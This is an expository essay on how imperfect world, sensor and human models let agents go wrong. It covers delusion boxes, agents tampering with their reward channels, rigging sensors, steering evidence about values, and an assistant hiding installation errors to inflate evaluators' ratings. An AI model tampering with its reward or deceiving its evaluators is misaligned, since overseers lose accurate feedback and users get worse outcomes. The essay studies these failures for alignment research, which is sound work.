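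Most errors do less harm than this. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give two examples of exploitable pairs at a horizon of 10. Their largest inversions are 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem rules out only inversions above 8.79 and 8.52, respectively. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a related worst-case bound in 525 simulated set-ups. At the median, the bound was about 65 times the real error, though in the closest case the real error reached 99.9 percent of the bound.

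A more serious practical difficulty is that $\delta$ measures the model's worst prediction. A model can predict past data almost perfectly and still have a $\delta$ near 1 because it badly mispredicts the effects of a single action absent from that data. The guaranteed horizon then shrinks towards $1 + \varepsilon$.

### Can a value prior stand in for a better world model?

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that every case of model exploitation can also count as a case of reward hacking. Whenever a wrong transition model reverses the ranking of two policies, some reward function reverses it under the right transition model. Value uncertainty might therefore seem to protect an agent against mistaken world models too, provided the agent prepares for enough mistaken reward functions.

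The construction shows why this does not follow. It counts how often each policy takes each action in each state, discounting later visits, and sets each reward to the worse policy's count minus the better policy's. On the original farm, where the real risk is 30 percent, the rewards are −10 for using the familiar pesticide on a healthy field, about 2.7 for using the new one on a healthy field, and about 7.3 for using the new one on a barren field. An agent with a perfect world model and these rewards would also choose the new pesticide, but the rewards are not a plausible account of what a farmer wants.

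To avoid being exploited, the agent would need a reward function that leads it to the right choice even when it plans with its wrong model. The same construction produces such a function if the two transition models swap roles. This function gives a reward of 10 for using the familiar pesticide on a healthy field, about −9.2 for using the new one there, and a small penalty for using the new one on a barren field. If the agent gave this function enough weight, it would keep using the familiar pesticide.

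But this function makes no reference to harvests and only favours one policy's actions over another's. The designers could write it down only if they knew which policy the model overrates, and anyone who knew that could correct the model. There is no reason for a prior over what people value to include this function, and evidence from farmers who care about harvests would count against it. The function also repairs only one comparison, so another inversion may need another function. A value prior could include something with the same effect by luck, as with the exaggerated penalty for poisoned groundwater, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

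The reduction does not work in the other direction. Suppose the true reward function rewards one action and the proxy rewards another, regardless of the state. The pair is hackable, but no mistake about transitions can change either function's ranking, because the state does not affect the reward.

Information about what people want can even make an error in the world model worse. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) illustrates this with a world model of a maze that wrongly lets the agent pass through a wall. Someone who compares two imagined routes by how well they do at the task may choose the impossible short cut, which reinforces the error, but will reject it if asked which route is more physically realistic. The paper's method trains the world model on judgements of realism. With 1,600 simulated judgements, it raised the accuracy of predicted transitions in 10-by-10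 mazes from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. The improvement came from information about how the maze works, which a preference for reaching the goal quickly does not contain.

### How much wrong beliefs can cost

An agent loses value only if its model leads it to choose the wrong policy. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, bound this loss for an agent that optimizes perfectly with imperfect knowledge. If its predictions are never off by more than $\epsilon$, in the sense in which $\delta$ measures error, the loss is at most

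$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}.$$

This is twice Lobel and Parr's $B$, because the agent may underrate the best policy by $B$ and overrate its chosen policy by $B$. Tětek and colleagues also bound the loss from a wrong utility function. If each step's utility lies between 0 and 1 and the agent misjudges it by at most $\epsilon$, the agent can lose at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

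| The agent's error | Maximum loss at $\gamma = 0.9$, out of 10 | Maximum loss at $\gamma = 0.99$, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities wrong by 0.01 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Predictions wrong by 0.01 | 1.65 | 99.5 |
| Predictions wrong by 0.001 | 0.18 | 18 |
| Predictions wrong by 0.0001 | 0.02 | 2 |

An error of 0.01 in the utilities loses the agent at most 2 percent of the attainable total at either discount factor. The maximum loss from the same error in predictions rises with the discount factor, from 16.5 percent to almost everything. A small prediction error can compound because the agent plans its later steps from a state that it may never reach. An error of 1 percent per step can give the predicted and real courses of events a 63 percent chance of diverging within 100 steps. The two kinds of error have different units, so the table does not show that a mistake about the world is worse than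 a mistake of the same size about values.

The figure of 99.5 is an upper limit, so the true worst case may be lower. But Tětek and colleagues construct a case in which the agent loses about two thirds of the total. In the farm example, one pesticide is harmless and another makes the field barren in 2 percent of seasons, but the agent thinks each has a 1 percent risk of doing so. It therefore sees no difference between them and happens to pick the dangerous one.

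### Mixtures of world models

An agent that is unsure which transition model is right can assign each a probability and average their predictions. The exploitability theorem does not directly cover such a mixture. Suppose the agent on the farm thinks the new pesticide's risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 30 percent. It predicts a risk of 15.5 percent at first, but after ten seasons of spraying without harm, it predicts 1.9 percent for the same pesticide on the same healthy field. No single transition model could give both predictions, because a transition model's predictions depend only on the present state and action.

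The standard way to turn such a problem back into one with a single transition model is to add the agent's current beliefs to the state, as *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) describes. But beliefs vary continuously, and the theorem assumes a finite number of states. Mixtures also change which policies are worth considering. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) proves that the best policy without memory for a mixture may never choose an action that is optimal in the current state under any of the mixture's models.

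This gap in the theorem does not make mixtures safe. For policies without memory, the average value across a finite number of models is still a ratio of polynomials, so an inversion exists wherever some adjustment raises that average and lowers the real value. The proof may fail at the step showing that gradients that always agree imply identical rankings.

The bound from Tětek and colleagues covers mixtures because it allows predictions to depend on everything the agent has seen. The bound depends on how wrong the mixture's predictions are, regardless of how many models it combines. At a discount factor of 0.99, a mixture whose predictions can be wrong by 0.01 has the same maximum loss as a single model with that error, 99.5 out of 100.

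## What happens when the agent is wrong about its sensors?

The proof that imperfect models are exploitable assumes the agent can see the current state of the world. Most agents get only sensor readings and must infer the state from them. Their world models therefore need a sensor model, which gives the probability of each reading in each state. If the sensor model is wrong, a bad plan can look good even when the agent predicts every reading correctly.

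The effect of such an error depends partly on whether the agent's utility function rates observations, such as a picture of a healthy field, or the state of the world, such as a healthy field. The two kinds of utility function give the same ratings as long as the pictures are accurate, but their ratings differ when the agent can change the pictures without changing the field.

### The delusion box

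In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that gives an agent full control over its own observations. At each step, the agent sends the box a program, and the box applies it to the incoming observation before passing the result to the agent. The box represents any real means of controlling observations, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers a reward.

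Ring and Orseau consider four kinds of agent and argue, without full proofs, that three would use the box. A reinforcement learner would set its reward permanently to the maximum of 1. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$, so the agent will use the box by the time $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar{r})$. If $\bar{r}$ is 0.8, the threshold is 83 percent. An agent whose goal is to receive certain observations would have the box produce them, and an agent that scores points for predicting its observations would have the box produce something predictable. The fourth agent tries to learn as much as possible and would not use the box, because the box would only hide the complicated outside world from it.

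Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, call the short-circuiting of a reward signal a rather extreme instance of Goodhart's law. This can happen even when the agent's world model is correct. The reinforcement learner knows exactly what the box does, and uses it because its utility function evaluates the signal.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed to remove this motive by calculating utility from the states of a model of the environment, which the agent infers from its past actions and observations. In one of Hibbard's examples, the world has three on-off variables. The agent observes two of them and receives a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third, which is a latent variable (one the agent infers but never observes). The agent can overwrite both of its observations.

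As long as the agent watches the world, it can work out the latent variable exactly. If it overwrites its observations, it has to extrapolate a pattern that has a 1 percent chance of breaking at every step. After 100 steps, its guess would be right only about 66 percent of the time. The agent therefore has a reason not to overwrite its observations. It would lose this reason in a fully predictable world, because once it had learned the pattern, it would no longer need observations.

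### A camera that the agent trusts too much

The utility function in Hibbard's example refers to a variable in the agent's model, which may not match the corresponding variable in the world. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that the remedy requires an accurate model, and notes that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die while drying their hair. An inaccurate sensor model can bring back the behaviour that the remedy should prevent.

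Suppose the agent on the farm watches a diseased field through a camera. A healthy field has a utility of 10 and a diseased one 0. The agent can treat the field, which works 80 percent of the time, or hang a photograph of a healthy field in front of the lens. An untreated field has a 20 percent chance of recovering by itself. The agent correctly predicts what the camera will show under each plan, but it uses a sensor model in which every picture is accurate.

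| Plan | Chance that the picture looks healthy | Chance that the field is healthy | Value in the model | Value in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the field | 80% | 80% | 8 | 8 |
| Hang the photograph | 100% | 20% | 10 | 2 |

The agent chooses the photograph because, in its model, the photograph cures the field. It isn't trying to cheat. Afterwards the camera shows a healthy field every day, as predicted, so the agent believes it has succeeded. An agent that valued the pictures themselves would have made the same choice. Uncertainty over values wouldn't prevent this, since every utility function that rates a healthy field above a diseased one favours the photograph in this model.

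A less trusting agent might give probability $h$ to the hypothesis that the photograph only fools the camera. The photograph is then worth $10 - 8h$ in its model, so the agent prefers treatment once $h$ exceeds 25 percent. But the camera cannot provide evidence about $h$, because both hypotheses predict the same pictures. The agent would need other evidence, such as the weight of the harvest.

### Corrupted evidence about values

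An agent that learns what people want must also rely on its sensors to do so. If its model of those sensors is wrong, it can both misjudge plans and misread the evidence about people's values.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* of an agent that infers a person's preferences from the person's actions. The person can be in either of two places and prefers the first. Whenever the person is in the second, they try to leave and succeed half the time, but a fault in the agent's perception makes every attempt to leave look like an attempt to stay.

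The agent has two hypotheses that explain this equally well. Either its perception is faulty and the person's attempts to leave succeed half the time, or its perception is sound and the person's attempts to stay fail half the time. If the agent considers faulty perception less likely, it will conclude that the person prefers the second place and keep them both there permanently. Watching the person for longer would not help, because the hypotheses predict the same observations. The agent's hypotheses included the right account of the person's preferences from the start, but its evidence could not make that account more probable.

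Everitt and colleagues note that this failure requires a more elaborate set-up than the corresponding failure of a reinforcement learner, so agents that learn from people's actions may be less vulnerable.

An agent may also have a motive to steer the evidence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes an agent that avoids asking a question about its values, or phrases the question so as to get the answer it prefers. *Cake, or death!*, a post about the same problem, considers an agent that chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

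$$\sum_w p(w \mid e,a) \sum_u u(w)\,p(C(u)\mid w),$$

where $e$ is the evidence so far, $w$ is a possible world, and $p(C(u) \mid w)$ is the probability that $u$ is the correct utility function in that world. The action affects which world comes about, and the world affects which utility function counts as correct. The agent may therefore do best by bringing about a world in which an easily satisfied utility function appears to be the right one.

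### Value reinforcement learning

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) tries to remove this motive from agents that learn values from a reward signal. Wireheading is their term for an agent taking control of its own reward signal. In their model, a person observes the state $s$ that results from the agent's action and assigns it a reward equal to the state's true utility. The agent receives a reward $r$, which may differ from the one the person assigned if something has interfered with the sensor.

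The agent has two sets of beliefs. The distribution $B$ contains its predictions about the world, including the probability $B(s \mid a)$ that action $a$ leads to state $s$ and the probability $B(r \mid s)$ of receiving reward $r$ there. The distribution $C$ contains its beliefs about values, starting from a prior $C(u)$ over utility functions. These imply a separate probability for each reward, $C(r \mid s)$, which is the total probability of the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$. To value an action, the agent averages over the states and rewards that might follow, and rates each state by the beliefs about values that it would then hold:

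$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r).$$

If the agent may take any action, this formula gives it no protection. After a reward of $r$, only utility functions with $u(s) = r$ still have nonzero probability, so the expected utility of the state is $r$ and the agent behaves exactly like a reinforcement learner.

Everitt (2016) illustrated this in a talk on the work with a version of the "cake or death" problem. The agent thinks two cases are equally likely, one where people value cake at 1 and death at 0, and one where the values are reversed. It can bake a cake, kill someone, or kill someone and rig the sensor to always give a reward of 1.

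| Action | Chance of a reward of 1 under $B$ | Chance of a reward of 1 under $C$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake a cake | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kill | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kill and rig the sensor | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The unconstrained agent kills someone, rigs the sensor, receives its reward and becomes certain that people wanted death. It uses two incompatible models of the sensor. It predicts that the rigged sensor will report 1 whatever people want, but then learns from the report as if the sensor were accurate.

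Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to actions for which the two sets of beliefs agree, so that $B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$ for every reward and every state the action might lead to. This rules out rigging the sensor, where the two probabilities are 1 and 0.5. Under this constraint, the agent's expected posterior over utility functions equals its prior, so the value of an action is its expected utility under the prior $C(u)$, as in the simplest form of Dewey's value learner. The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it cannot expect to gain by pushing its beliefs in a chosen direction. It may still kill someone, since baking and killing both have an expected utility of 0.5, but it would then receive a reward of 0 and learn that people wanted cake.

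The constraint relies on the consistency assumption that $B$ and $C$ give the same probabilities to rewards in every state where the sensor is accurate. Without this assumption, the constraint might forbid innocent actions. Everitt and Hutter also assume that sensors do not become corrupted by accident, so an agent without a motive to interfere with its sensor will receive accurate rewards.

Both assumptions can fail if the agent is wrong about which states are delusional, meaning states in which the sensor is not honest. Suppose the agent doesn't realize that its way of killing someone also jams the sensor at 1. It predicts a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, so the action satisfies the constraint. The agent has no particular reason to prefer this action, but if it breaks a tie by choosing it, it will conclude that people wanted death. A sensor that swaps 0 and 1 would satisfy the constraint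 even if the agent knew about the swap, because the probability of each reward would still be 0.5. Everitt and Hutter's theorem shows only that the agent has no incentive to corrupt its sensor. They accept that the agent may do so inadvertently and that someone else may corrupt it.

Errors about delusional states can also corrupt the prior. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving $C(u)$ from $B$ using a few states in which the designers are sure that the sensor is accurate. In their simulation, which had ten utility functions and seven reward levels, two well-chosen states were enough. But suppose the designers of the cake-or-death agent mistakenly included the state with the rigged sensor. The agent predicts a reward of 1 there with certainty, so the designers would derive a prior that gives the utility function favouring death a probability of 1, leaving no value uncertainty to protect the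 agent.

The alternative is to start with $C(u)$ and specify how each state distorts the reward. Everitt and Hutter think this would probably solve the problem directly, because the agent could then maximize the true reward instead of the one it receives. But they fear the distortions would be too hard to specify in most cases. Specifying them would amount to giving the agent a correct sensor model.

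*Value learners & wireheading* suggests that the agent could evaluate its plans with a model in which its actions don't affect how people revise its utility function. This removes the incentive to manipulate people, even if the model is false. But the agent could still learn the wrong values from a faulty sensor.

### What several sensors can establish

Everitt and colleagues ask when an agent can learn the true rewards from a channel that may be corrupt. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines the reward the agent observes there. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than the best policy for its world would.

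If any reward function and any corruption function are possible, no agent can do well in every case. For each possible world, there is another in which every state's true reward is 1 minus its original value, but the corruption makes the observed rewards identical. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its average true rewards in the two add up to 1. Everitt and colleagues show that every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. For example, a robot that gets a high reward in the shower may suspect that water has short-circuited its sensor, but if it bakes cakes instead, it has just as much reason to suspect the reward for cakes.

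Assuming that corruption is rare does not help much. Suppose an agent can move freely between states and knows that at most two of them are corrupt and that high rewards are plentiful. It visits every state, updates its beliefs by Bayes' law and settles in the state with the highest expected true reward. Given what it observed, that state may still have the lowest true reward, and the state that looked worst may have the highest. With 100 states that could be corrupt, the regret can be 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1. The agent is trying to maximize true reward and treats its observations only as evidence, so its utility function does not cause the failure.

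The agent can observe a state's reward only from within that state, so no other observation can contradict a falsely high reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore let the agent learn about a state from other states. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. They prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states when at most $q$ are corrupt. If at most two of the observing states are corrupt, five are enough, because the true reward will be observed from at least three of them, which is a majority.

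This solution assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. The assumption would fail if everyone in the house wrongly believed that robots belong in the shower, because the agent would get the same wrong answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues expect careful human evaluations and stories to meet their conditions more easily than ordinary rewards or observations of a person's behaviour. They propose that an agent without such data should pick at random among the states with high observed rewards. This limits regret to about 0.06 per step if at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and the world meets their other assumptions.

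Ordinary sensors can also share errors. If five groundwater meters each have an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, a majority of them will be wrong only 0.9 percent of the time. But if there is a 5 percent chance that none of them can detect the new pesticide, the majority will miss it at least 5 percent of the time, however many meters the agent adds.

Recent engineering research on tampered sensors relies on similar assumptions. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) assumes an attacker can falsify readings from a limited number of pedestrian counters but cannot change the physical world or the model used to check the readings. The attacks include replaying old readings and gradually adding a bias. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) compares separate radiation detectors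 under randomly chosen settings, so that one detector can reveal tampering with another during an arms-control inspection. The comparison must allow for harmless differences in manufacture and wear, which also change the output.

Modelling the possibility of tampering can improve results. *Recursive Binary Identification under Data Tampering and Non-Persistent Excitation* (2025) tested this on more than 140,000 emissions records from over 100 heavy diesel vehicles. In simulations with a tampering probability of 0.3, methods that accounted for this probability consistently did better than methods that ignored it. This supports modelling uncertainty about sensors, but someone has to supply the right probabilities. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) infers which sensors in a system are under attack, and notes that the chance of missing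 an attack is hard to estimate without representative attack data.

### Reward as intended and reward as recorded

Everitt and colleagues assume that messages about reward refer to something other than the messages themselves. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never confirm this assumption.

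Suppose the farmer writes a score from 0 to 10 on a board every evening, and a camera passes the number to the agent. One hypothesis is that the agent's goal is to satisfy the farmer, which is the reward as intended. Another is that its goal is to receive a high number from the camera, which is the reward as recorded. If the camera's number has always matched the farmer's judgement, both hypotheses fit the past data equally well, so Bayes' law leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the prior.

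The agent could run a test by holding a card with a 10 on it in front of the camera. The camera would record a 10, as the recorded-reward hypothesis predicts. The designers' explanation, that the card merely interrupted the message, would fit the result no better. The agent loses little by running the test, and if its reward is the recorded number, it can obtain the maximum every evening from then on.

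The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses, plans rationally while it is unsure of its goal, and does not start with a strong bias towards the intended goal. It also assumes that the agent can test the hypotheses without losing much, and that its actions are powerful enough to take control of the channel even if people try to stop it.

The assumption about bias is especially important because both hypotheses fit the data equally well. Say the farmer's usual score is 7, but would fall to 2 if the agent neglected the farm to hold up the card. Holding it up every evening gains the agent 3 points if its goal is the recorded number, and loses it 5 if its goal is the farmer's satisfaction. The agent should do so only if it gives the recorded-reward hypothesis a probability above 62.5 percent. If it always allowed for the possibility that the card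 had interrupted the message, its test would not change that probability. Designers could therefore avoid the problem if they could build in a strong prior for the intended goal, but they would have to specify that goal without relying on the reward to identify it. An agent that judged each plan by the worst plausible hypothesis would also leave the card alone.

Another objection is that trained agents may not treat reward as information about their goals at all. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview with one of the paper's authors, discusses whether such agents really optimize reward. Training might instead give an agent fixed goals, and it might use later observations only to learn how to achieve them. If so, the agent would never compare the two hypotheses, although its fixed goals could still be wrong. The assumption about actions also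 fails for some systems, such as a chess program that can only make legal moves and so cannot reach its reward channel.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

People who supervise an agent can also misread a sensor that the agent interprets correctly. For example, they may think the camera shows a healthy field, while the agent's world model correctly represents a photograph in front of the lens.

In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows in such cases, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that they contrasted two ways a system might answer questions. A "direct translator" reports what the system itself represents as true, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence they have. If asked whether the field is healthy, the direct translator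 would answer no and the human simulator would answer yes.

The two kinds of system give identical answers whenever people can work out the truth. If people train the system only on questions they answer correctly, they cannot tell from the training data which kind they have produced. If they also include questions they answer wrongly, the human simulator fits the data better. The same gap between readings and facts separates recorded from intended reward, but here the readings are those of the people supervising the system.

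There is some evidence that models already have the knowledge we would want to elicit. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* summarizes earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can recover information related to truth from a model's internal activity without labelled examples. Its own method trains a model under many different levels of oversight quality, in the hope that it will generalize to an ideal evaluator.

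*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no human labels and instead searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. But correct labels may not be the only ones that meet these criteria. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain features that people cannot detect and that are more salient to the model than truth. One such feature could be what a person would believe after seeing the camera footage, since a human simulator's answers would also be consistent and predictable.

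Researchers test elicitation methods on questions whose answers they already know. *MechELK* (2026), for example, evaluates its method on three open language models. One of its datasets pairs 1,200 factual questions with models trained to answer wrongly while retaining the correct answers, so researchers can count how often a method recovers the truth and how often it raises a false alarm. A good score shows that the method can find knowledge a model has learned to withhold. It is weaker evidence that the method would work on a photograph that has fooled everyone, because nobody has the right answer to check the method against.

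## Can beliefs about values be separated from beliefs about the world?

Dewey's formula multiplies a prediction by a valuation, which suggests that designers could build the two separately and keep improving the agent's world model without changing its distribution over utility functions. This requires two conditions that often fail. The utility functions must still make sense in the new world model, and the agent must be able to interpret evidence about values without relying on its beliefs about the world.

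### Values that refer to things in a model

John Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people's values are mostly functions of latent variables in their own world models. People infer trees, cars and other people's feelings from what they see and hear, and they care about the things themselves rather than their estimates of them. For example, someone can value a stranger's happiness even if they will never find out whether the stranger is happy.

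An AI that is supposed to help a person needs to know which variables in its own world model correspond to the variables the person cares about in theirs. Sometimes none do. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what satisfying that value would mean. Trees are an easier case. Even an alien with a very different world model could recognize them as a pattern, because examining one tree helps predict what others are like. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find out when such a correspondence exists and what it is.

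The AI could avoid the problem by judging its plans with the person's own world model, but it would then inherit that model's mistakes. A farmer who doesn't know that pesticides can reach groundwater would approve a plan that poisons it. If the AI uses its own, better model instead, the person's utility function may not be defined in that model. Asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds does not help much either. In Wentworth's imagined example, an AI that does this concludes that people mainly object to mass killings that appear in the news.

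### When the world model changes

The same difficulty arises within a single agent when it replaces its world model, which Peter de Blanc (2011) calls an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. For example, programmers might give an agent the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer evaluate states. Defining utility over observations would avoid the crisis, since the agent's possible observations stay the same, but de Blanc rejects this because people care about what the agent does to the world. Defining utility this way would also again give the agent a reason to use a delusion box to manipulate its own observations.

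De Blanc proposes translating the utility function from the old model to the new one. The method looks for a map from the new model's states to the old model's, and another map back, so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible. Each new state then gets the average utility of the old states it maps to.

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best mapping the program found matches each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and splits the new middle place about equally between the old second and third places. The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as one would hope.

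The translation is less convincing for other goals. Suppose the agent wanted to stand in the third of the four places. De Blanc's map gives the new fourth place a utility of 1 and the new third place about 0.5. This is right if the goal was to be one step from the right-hand end, but wrong if it was to be two steps from the left-hand end. Both descriptions referred to the same place in the old model, so the old utility function was the same for either goal. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

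Armstrong calls the wider problem model splintering. He and Rebecca Gorman define it as the breakdown of a model's features and concepts in the move to another model, and use "value splintering" for cases where the value function also becomes invalid. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) consider the problem ubiquitous because concepts shift as the world changes. *Reward splintering for AI design* gives the example of happiness, a label for features that usually occur together, such as contentment, genuine smiles and certain brain chemicals. A designer could create situations in which some of these features occur without the others.

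Value uncertainty can represent some errors in an agent's world model. If a farmer wants healthy soil, and a new treatment makes soil more fertile but kills the worms, the agent can consider one utility function that depends on fertility and another that depends on worms. But someone has to think of fertility and worms as separate variables before writing those functions. The list of possible utility functions therefore depends on the list of possible world models.

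### Gin and petrol

Even when everyone uses the same concepts, evidence about a person's values is hard to interpret unless you also know what they believe about the world. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined someone who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol because they believe the petrol is gin. An observer who knows what is in the bottle but ignores the person's beliefs might conclude that the person wants petrol.

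Suppose an agent sees someone drink a glass of petrol. Its prior probability that the person wants petrol is 0.01, and otherwise the person wants gin. People drink a glass with probability 0.9 if they think it contains what they want, and with probability 0.001 if they don't. If the agent assumes that the person knows what is in the glass, its probability that the person wants petrol becomes

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.001} \approx 0.90.$$

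A more careful agent infers the goal $g$ and the belief $b$ together from the action $a$. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for doing this over a sequence of actions. For a single action in a known state $s$, it reduces to

$$P(g, b \mid a, s) \propto P(g)\,P(b \mid s)\,P(a \mid b, g).$$

Say the agent allows a 20 percent chance that the person has mistaken the petrol for gin.

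| The person wants | The person thinks the glass contains | Prior | Chance of drinking | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gin | Gin | 0.198 | 0.9 | 95.7% |
| Gin | Petrol | 0.792 | 0.001 | 0.4% |
| Petrol | Petrol | 0.008 | 0.9 | 3.9% |
| Petrol | Gin | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001% |

The probability that the person wants petrol is now only 0.04. Both agents started with the same sensible prior over values. The first went wrong because it was mistaken about what the person believes. A person's beliefs are facts about the world, so the error was in the agent's world model.

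The table also shows why the agent has to keep the two kinds of belief together after seeing the evidence. Suppose it later learns that the person had read the label and knew the glass contained petrol. It should then discard the first and last rows, and the probability that the person wants petrol rises to 0.90. An agent that had stored only the separate conclusions "probably wants gin" and "probably made a mistake" would have no reason to revise its conclusion about gin when it learned that the person had not made a mistake.

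### Learning what people believe

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a method for inferring people's mistaken beliefs from their actions. They assume that people choose well, with some random noise, given the consequences they expect. They first observe people performing tasks with known rewards and find the beliefs that best explain their actions. They then use these beliefs to infer what people want in new tasks.

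In simulations on a grid, a standard method that assumed the simulated person had correct beliefs failed to learn that person's rewards, while the new two-stage method learned them accurately. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues say their method can in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes it too hard to learn the right beliefs.

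Knowing someone's rewards on one task may not be enough to infer their beliefs about the world. If they always pursue the same target, the method can explain any action by supposing that they expected it to take them straight there. Watching them pursue several targets rules out many such explanations.

Reddy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with thrusters. The players acted as though they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they expected a slower game. It then replaced each input with the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but the study tested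 whether the method could help people play a game, not whether it could infer unknown values. In the study's continuous tasks, the model of the player's beliefs had at most seven adjustable numbers.

The agent watching the drinker could use the same idea. If the person drank another glass from the same bottle, still unaware of any mistake, the probability that they want petrol would stay at about 3.9 percent. If the agent told them what was in the bottle and they refused the next glass, the probability would fall to 0.4 percent. The refusal is much more informative because the agent knows what the person believes when they refuse.

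### How much harm a wrong model of people does

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. An agent that treated these people as rational apart from random noise could estimate their rewards less accurately than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. The agent that assumes the drinker knows about the petrol has the same problem, because its probability that the person wants petrol was much more accurate before it observed any behaviour.

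An approximate model of people's mistakes may be good enough. In many of the simulations, an agent that knew the kind of irrationality but not its strength did much better than one that assumed random noise. Correctly modelled mistakes can even be more informative than rational behaviour. In a simulated driving task with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they wanted, so their behaviour provided almost no information. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which provided about half of the information needed to identify the reward function. Chan and colleagues caution that benefiting from irrationality in this way requires a precise model of it, and most of their results come from small artificial worlds.

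### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People's mistaken beliefs also affect reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour is better. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what the system does. An evaluator forms a belief about what happened and rates the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. If the training method assumes the evaluator saw everything, it rewards whatever looks good to the evaluator.

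In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5, whether or not the user sees an error, and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. When no error message appears, the evaluator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the assistant left the computer alone and a 20 percent chance that it hid a failure. The evaluator therefore rates a hidden failure at −1 and a visible one at −5. Ordinary training would teach the assistant that hiding the message is worth 4.

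Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for behaviour that increases the evaluator's overestimate in this way. They also define "overjustification", where the system sacrifices real performance to correct an evaluator's underestimate, for example by cluttering its output with detailed logs. They prove that if what the evaluator sees is fully determined by the state of the world, any system that this training leads away from the best policy must do at least one of the two.

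The obvious remedy is to tell the training method what the evaluator believes. In the example, let $x$ be how much better it is to leave the computer alone than to cause a visible failure, and let $y$ be how much better a hidden failure is than a visible one. The evaluator's ratings then imply

$$0.8x + 0.2y = 4.$$

The true values are $x = 5$ and $y = 0$, but $x = 0$ and $y = 20$ fit just as well and would make a hidden failure the best result. If the designers could specify that hiding an error gains the user nothing ($y = 0$), the correct value of $x$ would follow. More generally, Lang and colleagues show that when the evaluator's beliefs are known, feedback sometimes determines the value of every course of events up to a constant. In other cases, an ambiguity remains that no amount of feedback can remove, and it can be large enough to allow arbitrarily bad choices. Their experiments,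 which they describe as a proof of concept, show that modelling the evaluator's beliefs can still improve performance.

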